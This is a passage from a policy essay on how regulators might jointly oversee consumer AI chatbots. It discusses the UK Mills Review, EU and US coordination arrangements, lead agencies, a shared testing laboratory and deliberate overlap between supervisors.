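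The forum's membership is a more basic problem. Neither the medical regulator nor any transport regulator belongs to it, so no member's main job is to judge a chatbot's advice about chest pain or a warning light. Similar forums elsewhere share this weakness. *Collaborative Oversight*, an essay on such bodies in Britain, Canada, the Netherlands, Ireland and Australia, describes them as bringing together regulators of competition, privacy and communications.

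### What Mills wanted regulators to do together

The Mills Review treated coordination as necessary because Britain has neither an AI regulator nor a dedicated AI law. Mills wanted the FCA to check which existing committees and networks cover each kind of risk, so that none is missed. The review proposed that the FCA work mainly through the forum on consumer protection, data and competition. It also suggested that the forum consider how to involve other regulators and consumer bodies when AI raises issues outside its members' remits.

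Mills was particularly concerned about many firms relying on the same supplier. If a major model provider had an outage or a security breach, several banks could fail their customers at once, and no bank could prevent it alone. The review therefore proposes a joint plan for AI incidents that would set out who does what, when to escalate and how to communicate. The authorities would rehearse the plan.

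For fraud and cyberattacks, Mills recommends sharing intelligence earlier and building a closer relationship between the FCA and the AI Security Institute. Before any bank reports a loss, the institute may discover that a new model is good at impersonating customers.

Most of this needs no legislation, so the regulators could do it quickly. It also suits risks on which they already agree, but it would help less in a dispute about whether a chatbot's answers count as financial advice, because better-connected committees still couldn't extend the FCA's authority. Mills deals with that through a separate review of the regulatory perimeter, and suggests that the FCA ask the government for stronger arrangements if the existing ones prove inadequate.

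In October the FCA said it was incorporating six of the review's recommendations into existing work, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). Regulators will probably have to rely mainly on coordination for some time. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek common international safeguards before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home.

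### Arrangements in Brussels and Washington

The European Union has combined coordination with legal powers. The AI Act created a board with a representative from each member state, which helps national authorities apply the law consistently. When a national authority investigating a high-risk product can't get the information it needs about the underlying model, a problem sectoral regulators face everywhere, it can ask the AI Office for help. The AI Office can compel the developer to provide access, and must pass on what it considers relevant within 30 days.

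A medical or financial regulator elsewhere might want that arrangement, since the FDA has only proposed a voluntary file. But the power covers high-risk systems, which a general chatbot normally is not, and the main requirements for those systems have not yet taken effect. There is therefore little evidence of how well it works, and the AI Office does not appear to have published figures on joint cases.

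The United States does not appear to have a standing forum in which sectoral regulators coordinate on consumer AI. The closest equivalent is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The government made it the main point of contact for companies that want their models tested, and told it to work with the defence, energy and homeland security departments. It concentrates on national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, rather than on consumer harms such as bad medical or pension advice.

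American bank regulators coordinate, though not consistently. In April they jointly excluded generative AI from their guidance, but the OCC wrote its November framework alone. Cooperation among the states has had more visible results. The eight states that sued OpenAI on the same day in October had evidently coordinated, and each already had a consumer protection law to sue under.

### Putting one agency in charge

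Governments could go further and name a lead agency for each important use of general-purpose AI. The medical regulator, for example, might be responsible for answers about symptoms, whoever makes the chatbot. It would consult the other agencies but decide alone, whereas the lead regulator for each case in the British advice service needed everyone involved to approve the service's answer.

A lead agency makes neglect harder to excuse. If a chatbot kept telling people having heart attacks to wait until morning, Parliament and the public would know which agency to question.

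Agencies may compete for a popular subject or try to hand an expensive one to another agency, and a company can exploit the confusion. A fixed rule with a deadline, like the FDA's, would limit both problems. The FDA's rule lets the company's preference stand when officials are late, but a rule for AI probably shouldn't, since a developer would prefer the agency with the lightest rules. A minister or an independent official could make the choice instead.

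The lead agency would also need the power to demand evidence from developers, whatever they say their product is for. Without that power, the public would know which agency was in charge, but that agency could not help them.

### One laboratory for all regulators

A central technical body could test models for every regulator. Few agencies can afford their own specialists, and developers update their models often. If six regulators each tested every monthly update of the same model, they would run 72 evaluations a year and have to negotiate access six times. A central body could negotiate access once and run 12 evaluations, each including questions written by the medical, financial and transport regulators.

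Britain already has the beginnings of such a body in the AI Security Institute, though its testing is voluntary. Mills also recommends that the FCA build its own ability to assess models, so it does not have to rely on what firms and suppliers say about them. The review warns the FCA not to duplicate existing testing, but duplication will be hard to avoid if every regulator builds that ability separately.

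Critics might reasonably fear a bottleneck. Every regulator would depend on one queue, and a laboratory focused mainly on cyberattacks might test pension advice last. One faulty test could also mislead six agencies at once. And as Wang and colleagues point out, general tests can be a poor guide to how a model performs in a particular use.

These problems are manageable if the laboratory supplies evidence and leaves the decisions to regulators. A medical regulator could act on a serious complaint without waiting for the laboratory's results, and could run its own trials with patients. Regulators could also reserve part of the laboratory's time for each field.

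The regulators could ignore the laboratory's findings. American transport law offers a partial solution. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot write safety rules. The Secretary of Transportation must reply in writing within 90 days to any recommendation the Board sends him or her, and give reasons for any refusal. If an AI laboratory had a similar right to a reply and reported that a chatbot often missed signs of a stroke, the medical regulator would have to say publicly what it intended to do.

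### Overlap on purpose

Companies can sometimes choose their supervisor. In 2007 Countrywide, then one of the largest American mortgage lenders, moved from the OCC to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for being more lenient. Countrywide nearly collapsed within a year, and in 2010 Congress voted to abolish the thrift office. A chatbot developer makes a similar choice when it describes its product in terms that keep the product outside a medical regulator's remit.

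Deliberate overlap would make this choice less valuable by giving at least two agencies power over the same use. A disclaimer might take a chatbot out of medical device law, but a consumer protection authority could still examine whether its advice was dangerous. Freeman and Rossi give the example of an offshore oil rig, where a Coast Guard inspection may catch a safety problem that the drilling regulator missed.

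If both agencies must agree before either can act, a company can block action by winning over just one of them, but if each can act alone, it has to win over both. This is a variation on a point Biber makes about interest groups.

Whether two agencies are safer than one depends on how they respond to each other. Suppose a single regulator would miss 30% of serious problems. If two equally careful regulators worked independently, only 9% would get past both. But if each relaxed because the other was watching and began to miss 60%, then 36% would get past both, which is worse than with one regulator. Real agencies also share information and blind spots, so the benefit would usually be smaller than in the first example.

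The more familiar complaint about overlapping oversight is that a company might have to submit the same evidence twice, and could receive contradictory instructions if one agency wanted a chatbot to explain more and the other wanted it to refuse more questions. This would be hardest for small developers. Agencies could reduce the burden by accepting a common set of test results and writing joint standards, as the EPA and NHTSA did for cars. They could also limit the overlap to widely used products and to advice that can do serious harm.

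Joint standards would not stop the agencies from leaving the work to each other. To prevent that, lawmakers could place both agencies under a duty to reply like the one in transport safety. If a hospital reported that patients had delayed treatment on a chatbot's advice, each agency would have to say within a fixed time whether it would investigate and, if not, why.
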